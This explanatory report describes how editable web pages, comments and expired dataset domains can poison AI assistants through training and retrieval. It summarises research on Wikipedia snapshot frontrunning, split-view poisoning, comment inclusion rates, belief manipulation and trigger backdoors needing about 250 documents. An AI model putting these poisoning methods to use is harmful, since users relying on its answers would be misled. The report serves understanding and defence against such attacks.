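# How editable web pages can poison an AI assistant's answers, and why the poisoned answers stay confident

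## How editable pages reach an AI assistant's answers

Data poisoning means placing false or manipulative text where an AI model will learn from it or retrieve it, in order to change the model's output. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude get much of their information from the open web, which includes editable pages that outsiders can change or add to, such as wiki articles, community-maintained documentation and comment threads. Anyone who can edit such a page has some chance, often a small one, of changing what an assistant tells other people.

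Suppose a small firm sold an irrigation pump called the Veldane 40 for a few years, and its shaft seal has to be replaced after 400 running hours. Owners keep a manual on a wiki, and somebody edits only that number, changing it to 4,000. A farmer who asks an assistant when to replace the seal may now get the answer "4,000 hours" in a fluent sentence, perhaps with a link to the manual. Hardly any other page mentions the pump, so there is little to contradict the edit. A subject like this, with little reliable text and a few dominant pages, is called a data void.

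The false figure can reach the farmer by two routes, and the damage lasts much longer on one than on the other.

### The training route

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text collected mostly from the web. Programs called crawlers fetch the pages automatically. OpenAI runs GPTBot and Anthropic runs ClaudeBot to collect text that may go into training. Several openly documented training datasets start instead from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

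*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages that text on a web page must pass through before a model learns from it. Somebody must first be able to place the text on the page. The crawler must then fetch that page, and the extraction software, which strips out menus and other clutter, must keep the passage. The page must then pass several filters. In the pipeline that Graf and colleagues describe, simple rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols; a language detector removes pages that are not in English; and a classifier scores the writing and removes pages below a threshold.

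All of these filters evaluate whole documents, and nobody designed them to find planted text. The pump manual is equally decent technical writing whether the figure in it is 400 or 4,000.

Once the model has trained on the page, the figure is stored as a slight shift in the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine which word comes next, so no one can look up the sentence and delete it. Post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, starts from those parameters. Correcting the wiki doesn't change the finished model. Undoing the poisoning may require retraining from scratch, as Graf and colleagues point out, so for most purposes the effect lasts until the developer replaces the model. The replacement can pick up the same error if the developer trains it on the same stored copy of the page.

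### The retrieval route

Retrieval means fetching documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model as context for its answer. Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*. A language model turns the farmer's question into several search queries. A search engine returns its highest-ranked pages for each query, the system condenses them, and the model uses the condensed text to write an answer with citations. The false limit can appear in that answer only if the search returns the manual and the model uses it.

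An edited page can affect an assistant's answer only if a search returns it during that run. This is true even of the assistants studied in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), which run many rounds of searching before they write a long report. Even when a search returns the page, the model may not receive all of it. Some systems pass on only the snippet, the couple of dozen words that a search engine prints under each result, so a false figure further down the page never reaches the model.

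On this route, the effect ends when somebody corrects the page or the search stops returning it. Search engines answer from an index, a stored copy of the web that lags behind the live pages, so a false edit can keep affecting answers for a while after it is corrected. For the same reason, an edit that lasts only ten minutes may never enter the index. False text can also remain on sites that copied the page. In 2005, a false biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler stood on Wikipedia for about four months, and after the correction it stayed up for three more weeks on sites that republished Wikipedia's text.

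A single crawl can supply pages for both training and retrieval. OpenAI has separate bots for training (GPTBot), for its search feature (OAI-SearchBot) and for opening a page when a user's question requires it (ChatGPT-User), but if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, the company may use one crawl for both purposes. Anthropic makes the same division with ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. A site owner who blocks only the training bot therefore still allows retrieval. Blocking ClaudeBot also excludes only the site's future material from training, so it doesn't affect text already collected.

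### Who can change a page, and who checks

The wiki is the clearest example of an editable source, but the assistant could also answer the farmer's question from the manufacturer's documentation or support forum, or from a blog post with comments.

| Source | What an outsider can do | When somebody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Open wiki | Rewrite or delete existing text, often without an account | Mostly after publication |
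| Wiki with prior review | Submit the same changes | Before ordinary readers see them |
| Vendor documentation in a public repository | Propose a change | Before publication, when a maintainer accepts or refuses it |
| User notes and support forums | Add text beside the official text | On forums usually after publication; for notes it varies |
| Ordinary page with comments | Add text below the article | Whenever the site owner chooses, which can mean never |

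Zhang and colleagues separate open-edit sites, such as Wikipedia, from append-only ones, such as Reddit and community forums. An edit to the wiki replaces the pump's true limit of 400 with the false 4,000. On a forum, an attacker can only post the false limit alongside someone else's true one, so an assistant that reads the whole thread gets both.

Wikipedia has the best-documented checking of any editable source. Most of its pages accept edits from people without an account, and an edit goes live at once. *HelloFresh* (2024) reports that editors made around 7 million edits in January 2024, about 300,000 of which were later undone. *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia*, a research task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker of Wikipedia's parent organisation, sorts the checking by speed. Filters block some edits before publication, and bots undo others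 within seconds. Volunteers who watch the list of recent changes catch more within seconds or minutes. Any bad edits that remain stay up until an editor happens to notice them, typically days later and in rare cases years later.

When Wikipedia editors catch a bad edit, they usually catch it early. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) counts 16,381 newcomer edits that Wikipedia had tagged as reverted. Editors undid 12,666 of them (about 77%) within 48 hours, including 1,375 that the newcomers undid themselves. But this count leaves out bad edits that nobody noticed, and a changed number is easy to miss. Cobb's *Study of vandalism survival times* (2009) found that half of all vandalism on English Wikipedia disappeared within four minutes, while some subtle cases survived for months or years.

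When a Wikipedia article cited a scientific paper that was later retracted, the median time to a correction was 3.68 years, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026). These cases differ from malicious edits because the citation was sound when it was added, so patrols had no suspicious change to catch. They still suggest how long a wrong statement can last once it looks like ordinary text. Deliberate falsehoods can last even longer, as when one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia that, according to Zhang and colleagues, went undiscovered for over a decade.

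Some wikis review edits before publishing them. German Wikipedia adopted such a system in 2008, and it spread to 25 language editions before enthusiasm faded, according to *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024). A crawler that visits as an ordinary reader gets the approved version of the page. Review also delays publication. In German Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* (2024), edits by logged-out users waited a median of 29 minutes but an average of almost 27 hours, because a small number waited for many days. The reviewers are established users making spot checks, and they might not look up the seal life of an obscure pump. The pump's own wiki probably has no such system and very few people watching it.

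The official text of vendor documentation is usually safer. Many companies keep it in a public repository, a shared store of files with a full history of changes, where anyone may propose an edit but an employee or trusted volunteer has to accept it. Protection then depends on how carefully that person reads the edit. User notes and forum posts are less safe because they appear on the vendor's own website and can pass for the vendor's own words. Mochizuki and Noguchi rank sources by how hard it is to publish on them, with platforms and self-owned sites rated low, media and other companies medium, and universities and governments high. A ranking by publisher can place a manufacturer's support forum in the medium band even though any customer can write there.

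Of all editable pages, comment sections are checked the least consistently. In a sample of Common Crawl from late 2025, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comment systems, 85% of which used WordPress, a common blogging platform. On 84,429 of the pages (23%), the comment form appeared to accept posts from people without an account. That may be an overestimate, because some defences against automated posting do not show in a page's code.

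### False beliefs, backdoors and broken output

The pump edit is an example of belief manipulation, which is poisoning that makes a model state a chosen claim or preference without needing a trigger phrase. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) stresses that such an attack affects every user who raises the subject. It also notes an obvious motive, since companies would like chatbots to recommend their products.

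A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) treats backdoors as a special type of data poisoning. They have received disproportionate research attention, and the often-quoted finding that 250 poisoned documents can be enough is about backdoors. They suit an attacker who will later control or predict the input. They don't suit someone who wants farmers in general to believe the 4,000-hour figure, because farmers won't type the trigger.

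Other attacks aim only to make the output worse. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts poisoning that lowers overall performance with backdoors that keep normal accuracy on clean inputs. An attack can combine the two. The denial-of-service attack in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* makes the model produce gibberish, but only after a trigger. Readers can see that gibberish is wrong, but a wrong figure for seal life looks the same to them as a correct one.

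This differs from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page and succeeds if the model obeys them as though they came from its user. The pump edit contains no instructions. An assistant that repeats the false limit is doing its ordinary job of reading a page and reporting what is on it. Software that looks for hidden commands will therefore not flag the manual, and a model that resists such commands perfectly can still give the farmer the wrong number.

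### Why the other answers stay the same

A targeted attack is poisoning meant to change answers on one subject and leave all others as they were. Retrieval isolates the change almost automatically, because the assistant fetches the pump manual for questions about the pump and other pages for questions about tractors. Zhang and colleagues observe that even within a single long report, the poisoning adds or alters a small amount of text and leaves the rest unchanged.

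In pretraining, every document adjusts the same set of parameters. The model gets a stretch of text and assigns a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the average of −log *p* as small as possible. An idealised model does this best by giving each continuation a probability equal to its frequency after that same context in the training text. Suppose the collection contains nine pages on the Veldane's seal, of which three give 400 hours and six give 4,000. The ideal prediction after "the Veldane 40 seal lasts" is then 4,000 with probability 6/9, or 67%. Even if the whole collection has a billion pages, so that the poisoned share is only about six in a billion, the prediction depends almost entirely on the nine pages about the seal.

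Thousands of manuals for other pumps still train the model to give the right limits for those pumps. Real models only approximate the ideal, so a little of the error could spread to answers about similar products. But a standard test of general knowledge would almost certainly not detect it, since no such test includes questions about the Veldane.

### Confidence and calibration

The assistant does not sound doubtful about the false limit. Confidence is how sure an answer appears, and researchers measure it in three ways.

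- **Token probabilities.** A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. If "4,000" takes two tokens with probabilities 0.95 and 0.98, the model's confidence in the figure is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%.
- **Agreement between repeated answers.** Assistants usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. If nine of ten attempts give 4,000 hours, agreement is 90%.
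- **Wording.** "The seal lasts 4,000 hours" is more confident than "the seal probably lasts around 4,000 hours".

These three measures can give different results. A model may state a number without hedging even though it gave that number a probability of only 40%, and a user who sees only the sentence can't tell. None of the measures compares the answer with an actual pump.

Calibration is the match between confidence and the rate at which answers are correct. A perfectly calibrated model is right on a fraction *c* of the answers it gives with confidence *c*. For example, if an assistant answers 100 questions about farm machinery with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on those questions when 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are correct.

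Now suppose someone falsifies the pages behind three of the correct answers given at 90% confidence, including the one about the Veldane's seal, and the assistant's confidence stays the same, as it may well do when the model has no better information to weigh against the false text. The assistant now gets 87 of those 100 questions right, three fewer than its confidence implies. But chance alone moves a count like this by about three either way (the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3), so an auditor checking the assistant's calibration would see nothing unusual. The farmer's question, however, now gets a wrong answer at 90% confidence every time anyone asks it.

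## Estimating whether a false edit reaches the training data

On the training route, the farmer gets the wrong answer only if the false seal life ends up in the text that a developer trains on. The inclusion probability is the chance that an attempted insertion gets that far. Researchers have published two relevant estimates, which measure different things: 6.5% for a carefully timed edit to English Wikipedia, and about 0.13% for a comment on a web page.

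### Why a snapshot keeps an edit that editors undo

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider can get text into a training set. Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could do this and studied the effects. The paper appeared at a security conference in 2024 and is still the usual starting point.

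A false edit to Wikipedia can reach the training data even though editors undo much of the vandalism within minutes. Developers usually train on snapshots, which are downloadable copies of all Wikipedia's articles. Wikipedia publishes them and asks developers to use them instead of scraping the live site. If a false edit is on the page when the snapshot process copies it, the snapshot keeps the false text even if an editor reverts the edit five minutes later.

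An edit made at a random moment will usually miss the snapshot. In 2022 English Wikipedia produced two snapshots a month, on average about 365 hours apart, so an edit that stood for two hours had a chance of roughly 2/365, or half a percent, of being copied. But Wikipedia copied its articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, and the progress was public, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, in most cases to within about half an hour. An attacker could use that prediction to make a false edit just before the copy, an attack they named frontrunning.

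The researchers estimated this from past edits, without making any of their own. They took every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022, identified the reverts by the words editors use in their edit comments, and measured how long each undone edit had stood. About 32% had stood for more than an hour.

A timed edit fails if the process has already copied the article, or if an editor reverts the edit before the copy. For article *i*, the chance of success is therefore *b*ᵢ × (1 − *r*ᵢ), where *b*ᵢ is 1 if the edit comes before the copy and 0 otherwise, and *r*ᵢ is the probability that an editor reverts the edit before the article is copied. With the best choice of timing, the average chance of success across all articles was 6.5%.

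That is much lower than 32% because the researchers counted conservatively. Wikipedia doesn't record when the process copied each article, so they could only infer a window of time from which edits appeared in the copy. They counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the window began and was still in place when the window ended. Many edits that would probably have succeeded therefore count as failures.

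Other assumptions push the figure up. The calculation leaves out bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, so the authors don't expect anyone to alter 6.5% of the encyclopedia. The figure is better read as a cautious estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit to an average article reaches the training data. The authors also chose the best timing with hindsight, though they allowed only one attempt per article.

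The revert times are also incomplete, because they come only from edits that somebody caught. If nobody notices a changed number, it goes into every later snapshot, so the attacker doesn't need to time the edit.

Even edits that someone catches often last long enough to be copied into a snapshot. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) counted about 467 million undone edits across all of Wikimedia's wikis. Editors undid 55% of them within 48 hours, but 35% lasted into a later calendar month, so a snapshot taken on the 1st would normally have included them. The 35% figure overstates how often vandalism lasts that long, because the count covers every kind of revert in every year. On some small-language dictionaries, more than 95% of the undone edits lasted into a later month, which looks more like routine maintenance than sabotage.

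Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets. Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and got between 0.95% and 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Twenty-two of the 35 had higher figures than English. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a given page will be copied. Datasets for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because there is less other text.

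### Pages that change after a dataset has listed them

The second attack in the same paper does not require the attacker to act before editors revert a change. Many image datasets are too large or too legally awkward to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each picture, and users download the pictures from the original sites. Those sites can change after the list is published. If a domain name expires, whoever buys it controls what all later users of the dataset download from it. The paper's term for this is split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

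At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 408 million images it lists. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such old datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they returned an error message each time. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way, and found none.

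The $60 gives an attacker control of images but not their captions. Text collections built from Common Crawl avoid this problem because the archive stores the pages themselves rather than links to them. But text can have the same weakness. A developer who checks the pump manual in March, puts the wiki on a list of approved sites and crawls it again in September trains on the September version after checking only the March one.

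### What the maintainers changed

The standard protection against a changed file is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's exact contents. If the maintainer publishes the hash with the file's address, users can discard any file that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the ten datasets, those of six published hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

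Few users can apply that check without losing a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Most of the mismatched images had probably just been harmlessly resized or re-encoded. The maintainers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional for this reason, and three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

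Wikipedia's side is less clear. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem before the paper came out, and the paper suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back until editors had caught up. In January 2026, Wikimedia went from two snapshots a month to one and released a new set of export files alongside the old ones, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The aim was to guarantee a level of service, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. Neither record mentions poisoning, random order or a holding period.

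Halving the number of snapshots halves the occasions on which a short-lived edit can slip in by accident, but it doesn't help against a timed edit, which needs only one snapshot. The new files also come with hashes, which engineers added under the Wikimedia Foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. A hash lets a user confirm that the downloaded file is the one Wikimedia published, but it will still match if Wikimedia copied a false edit into the file.

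### Following a comment through the filters

The estimate for Wikipedia stops at the snapshot and doesn't include what a developer's filters do afterwards. It also concerns a small part of the data. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training collection behind the Olmo 3 language models. Graf and colleagues looked at the rest of the web and followed planted comments all the way to the finished collection. Their method, which they named HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

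P(included) = P(page carries comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

Each factor applies only to pages that got through the previous stage. To estimate the first factor, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in saved copies of these pages with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging about 38 words. They ran the copies through the extraction program that Dolma 3's makers use, and 71.9% of the planted comments remained in the extracted text.

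The filters removed far more. The rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses passed 28.8% of the pages, the English filter passed 40.4% of what remained, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of that. Multiplied together, these give 5.5%. Starting from a million crawled pages, the numbers fall like this:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
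| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Simple rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The result is about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, but the stage-by-stage figures support the lower number.

Nearly all of the lost pages would have been filtered out even without the planted false text. With the original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed the filters, compared with 5.5% with the planted ones. The researchers also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival. The filters score whole pages, and 38 words don't change the score very much.

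The same formula gives a rough estimate for the pump manual. The first factor is 1 because the wiki accepted the edit, and the second is probably close to 1 because the figure is in the main text. The edit's chance of reaching the training data is therefore roughly the share of such manuals that pass the filters.

### How many attempts 250 documents would take

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, getting *n* documents included takes *n*/*p* attempts on average. Graf and colleagues use *n* = 250, the poison count (the absolute number of poisoned documents) that was enough for a backdoor in the often-quoted experiment. This takes about 190,000 attempts if *p* is 0.13%, and about 167,000 if it is 0.15%. They consider 100,000 to a million pages within reach of automated commenting software.

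The 190,000 includes attempts on pages with no comments, which an attacker would skip. On pages with comments, the chance of success is 0.719 × 0.055, or just under 4%, so getting 250 documents in takes about 6,300 pages. The 4% is also fairer to compare with the 6.5% for Wikipedia, though the Wikipedia figure still leaves out the filters.

The estimate could also be too high, because only 23% of the pages with comment systems appeared to accept posts without an account. If that share also holds for the 3.4%, the overall probability drops to about 0.03% and the number of attempts rises above 800,000. An attacker could register accounts, but site owners also delete spam, which the estimate doesn't include.

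The estimate also leaves out timing. The web text for *Olmo 3* (2025) comes from crawls up to 31 December 2024, so a comment posted the following week could not have reached that model through those crawls. A planted comment can reach the training data only if it stays up until a crawler returns and a developer then uses that crawl.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share, 0.067%. The comparison fairly shows how much of the raw material is open to outsiders, but nobody could poison that much of it, because they would have to comment on every page in the archive that has comments. *Olmo 3* started from 252.6 billion crawled documents, counting repeat visits, and 3.4% of those is over 8 billion. The 0.13% is also a share of crawled pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the finished collection. A "poisoned" document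 here is mostly an ordinary web page with 38 false words in it.

Repeat visits by the crawler also cast doubt on the estimate. Removing duplicate documents made no difference to survival in the researchers' test, but their sample came from a single crawl, which contains few duplicates. Deduplication removes far more across a full archive. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a training collection built from twelve years of Common Crawl, reports that deleting exact copies left 41.4 billion of 184.9 billion documents, or 22.4%.

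A planted comment can survive deduplication, which keeps one copy of each distinct page. If a crawler fetched the same poisoned page five times, one copy of the false text would remain. That still cuts the number of poisoned copies to a fifth, which matters because an attacker would be trying to reach a certain number. *Olmo 3* also describes removing repeated passages from inside documents. The estimate doesn't cover this step, which might catch the same comment pasted across many pages.

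### Advertisements and rewriting

Strangers can put text on other people's pages through advertisements as well as comments. Graf and colleagues tested advertising with the same method and found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. In 92.9% of the slots, the archive held only an empty placeholder. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser runs the scripts that fetch the advertisements.

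Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a real browser. About three quarters of the slots now held an advertisement inside a frame from another site, whose contents don't become part of the page's text. A further 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but this was automatic topic suggestions and stray code, none of it written by advertisers. The second factor in the formula is therefore zero, which makes the estimate zero whatever the other factors are.

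Rewriting is a possible extra stage for text that has passed the filters. Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose and train on the result. The researchers took pages that had passed every filter and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase them paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. What survived depended on the kind of poison:

| Planted text | Pages tested | Still present after rewriting |
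|---|---|---|
| Claim that one product or company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |
| Trigger string for unsafe answers | 300 | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |

A paraphrase is supposed to change the wording but keep the meaning. Rewriting destroys nearly all backdoors because they depend on exact wording, but about two thirds of belief manipulation survived because it depends on meaning. Training only on rewritten pages would therefore be a modest obstacle, lowering the 0.13% to about 0.09% and raising the number of attempts needed for 250 documents from 190,000 to some 290,000. A model that rewrites "the seal lasts 4,000 hours" would normally keep the number, and the cleaner prose may even make the sentence look more trustworthy.

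### Other filters, and text that really got in

All the filtering figures from Graf and colleagues come from one pipeline, and the researchers posted nothing on live sites. They tested posting on private copies of WordPress, where they could comment without an account and the comments appeared in the extracted text. Real sites may have defences that a default installation lacks.

Better evidence on both points comes from people who put bad text on the web deliberately to spite AI companies. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied several of their tools. One of these, Poison Fountain, serves crawlers fluent text and program code with deliberate errors. The researchers checked 322 samples by hand and found at least one defect in 68% of them. They then ran its text through the published filters of three other open training collections, together with genuine software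 documentation and an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl:

| Share that passes | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine software documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The estimate varies by a factor of several hundred between pipelines, so the 5.5% from Dolma 3's filters doesn't generalize to other filters. In the middle row, which is relevant to the pump manual, genuine documentation passed FineWeb's filters less often than deliberately wrong text. This is largely because FineWeb requires most words to contain a letter, and technical pages are full of numbers and symbols. A pump manual contains less code than software documentation, so it might pass more often. Still, one developer's filters could easily remove a manual with the correct figure while another's let through a manual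 with the false one.

The filters did little to keep out defective program code. Those used for the training data of StarCoder2, a family of open models that write code, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The share of checked samples that were defective fell only from 66.5% before filtering to 65.2% after.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in the Common Crawl archives for January to June 2026. They then searched part of FineWeb, a released training collection built from older crawls, to see whether any text of this kind had passed its filters. Only one of the three sites, a maze of machine-generated nonsense called Nepenthes, was old enough to appear there. The two crawls they searched had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and one was in the finished collection. Their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters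 had passed 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, which predicts 1.08 out of 36. One page is weak evidence, but it is a real case of planted text reaching a training collection, and it fits the kind of estimate that Graf and colleagues made by simulation. The Nepenthes pages had a better chance than a comment would, though, because the tool's developer owned the site and nobody was going to delete them.

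These studies cover only public pipelines. The companies behind the most widely used assistants run their own crawlers and don't publish what these fetch or store, and their filters may be stricter or looser than the public ones. Nobody outside the companies can yet quantify any of the three factors for those assistants.

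## Estimating how little poisoned text changes a trained model

The amount of poisoned text needed in the training data to change what a model says depends mainly on the attacker's goal. About 250 documents can make a model print gibberish after a trigger, however large the training collection is. Researchers have found no similar fixed number for belief manipulation. They have shifted models' preferences by poisoning 0.001% of the training tokens, but in the larger models most of that shift disappeared during post-training.

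Experiments report the amount of poison as a share or as a count, and one converts into the other:

poisoned share = (poison count × average tokens per document) ÷ total training tokens

If poisoned documents average 1,000 tokens, 0.001% of a 100-billion-token collection is 1,000 documents, and 0.001% of a 2-trillion-token collection is 20,000. Training on more text therefore makes an attack harder if it needs a fixed share of the collection, but not if it needs a fixed number of documents.

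### What outlasts post-training at a share of 0.1%

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reports the first test of whether poison from pretraining outlasts post-training. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good example answers, and then with direct preference optimisation, which teaches it to favour the better of two answers.

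After both steps, models with the gibberish backdoor responded with gibberish to as many as 100% of the prompts that contained the trigger. Another backdoor, which makes a model repeat its private instructions, leaked more text than a hand-written extraction attack at every model size except the smallest. A backdoor meant to switch off the model's refusals failed because the models had never learned to write coherent harmful answers, not because of post-training.

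To test belief manipulation, the researchers used 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts. One planted claim was that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each pair, they put 40 questions with the planted answer into the training data and kept 10 more for testing. The attack succeeded on a test question if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite one. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts.

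The dose was very large, though. A hundred pairs with 40 questions each make 4,000 short dialogues. Dividing 100 million tokens among them gives 25,000 tokens per dialogue, so the models were probably trained on each one hundreds of times. In data collected from the web, deduplication would remove many of those copies.

The paper also reports an effect at a much smaller share, 0.001%, but only for the gibberish backdoor. The researchers chose that attack for the tests at lower shares because it was their strongest, and they never tested belief manipulation below 0.1%.

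The argument that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's training data relies on Wikipedia. An attacker could change 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the training data for an earlier Olmo model. Multiplying the two gives about 0.27%. But nobody is likely to edit that much of Wikipedia, and its share is far smaller in Dolma 3, a newer training set, where the same calculation gives about 0.004%.

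### False medical text at a share of 0.001%

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested false claims at much lower shares. They worked with The Pile, a public collection of training text. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that they chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and found over 14 million references to them. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of these fields with convincing false articles written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model.

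Models trained on the altered collection produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful text about other medical subjects, so the attack was less targeted than the pump edit would be. That is a drawback for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, because it gives users more chances to run into a wrong answer.

The researchers then reduced the share of false text step by step. When it made up only 0.001% of all training tokens, over 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot. That figure presumably includes mistakes that a clean model would also make. The physician Babatunde Carew, in a summary for other doctors, puts the increase over unaltered models at about 5%, with a p-value of 0.038. If the poison had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in about one test out of 26. This is fairly weak evidence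 for an effect at the lowest share, and it comes from a single training collection.

Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning 0.001% of the training data for the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to write. That share is 20 million tokens, so each article would have about 500 tokens and cost less than a quarter of a cent.

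The $100 doesn't include getting the articles into the training data. The inclusion probability for pages with comments is just under 4%, so 40,000 successful insertions would take about a million pages. The estimate also assumes that a larger model needs the same share of poisoned text as a smaller one. If it needs only the same number of poisoned articles, 40,000 is too high.

Standard medical tests did not reveal the damage. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers tried, which NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, describes as unexpected. Even if some questions depend on a planted falsehood, an extra error in one answer out of twenty could easily go unnoticed in the average score. A hospital that chose its assistant by benchmark score would have no reason to prefer the clean model.

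The researchers also tried instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and changing the prompts, but neither repaired the poisoned models. A filter that checks each answer against a database of medical knowledge worked better.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, questioned whether the share of poisoned text is the right measure. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main runs, they used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text at random. Each poisoned document contained a little ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens.

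The attack's success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output. Perplexity is high when text is unpredictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every size of model by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. As a share of training tokens, that is:

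- for the 13-billion-parameter model, 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%
- for the 600-million-parameter model, 420,000 ÷ 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%

The largest model needed no more than 250 poisoned documents, the same as the smallest. If success depended on the share of poisoned text, the largest model would have needed the same 0.0035% as the smallest, or about 5,400 documents.

The idealised model from the beginning of this report, which copies the frequencies in its training text, helps explain why. No ordinary page contains the trigger, so gibberish follows the trigger every time it appears in the training text. Another 200 billion tokens of clean text add no counterexamples. A real model, however, needs enough examples to learn the pattern, and the extra clean training could weaken what it has learned. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for this because they learn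 more from each example.

The same result held for a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. The researchers took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. The backdoor's success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and their share of the data made little difference.

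The word "near-constant" in the paper's title is accurate, because the required count does grow slightly in some settings. The researchers also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results. With *n* examples in total, of which β are poisoned, it is:

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they grow.

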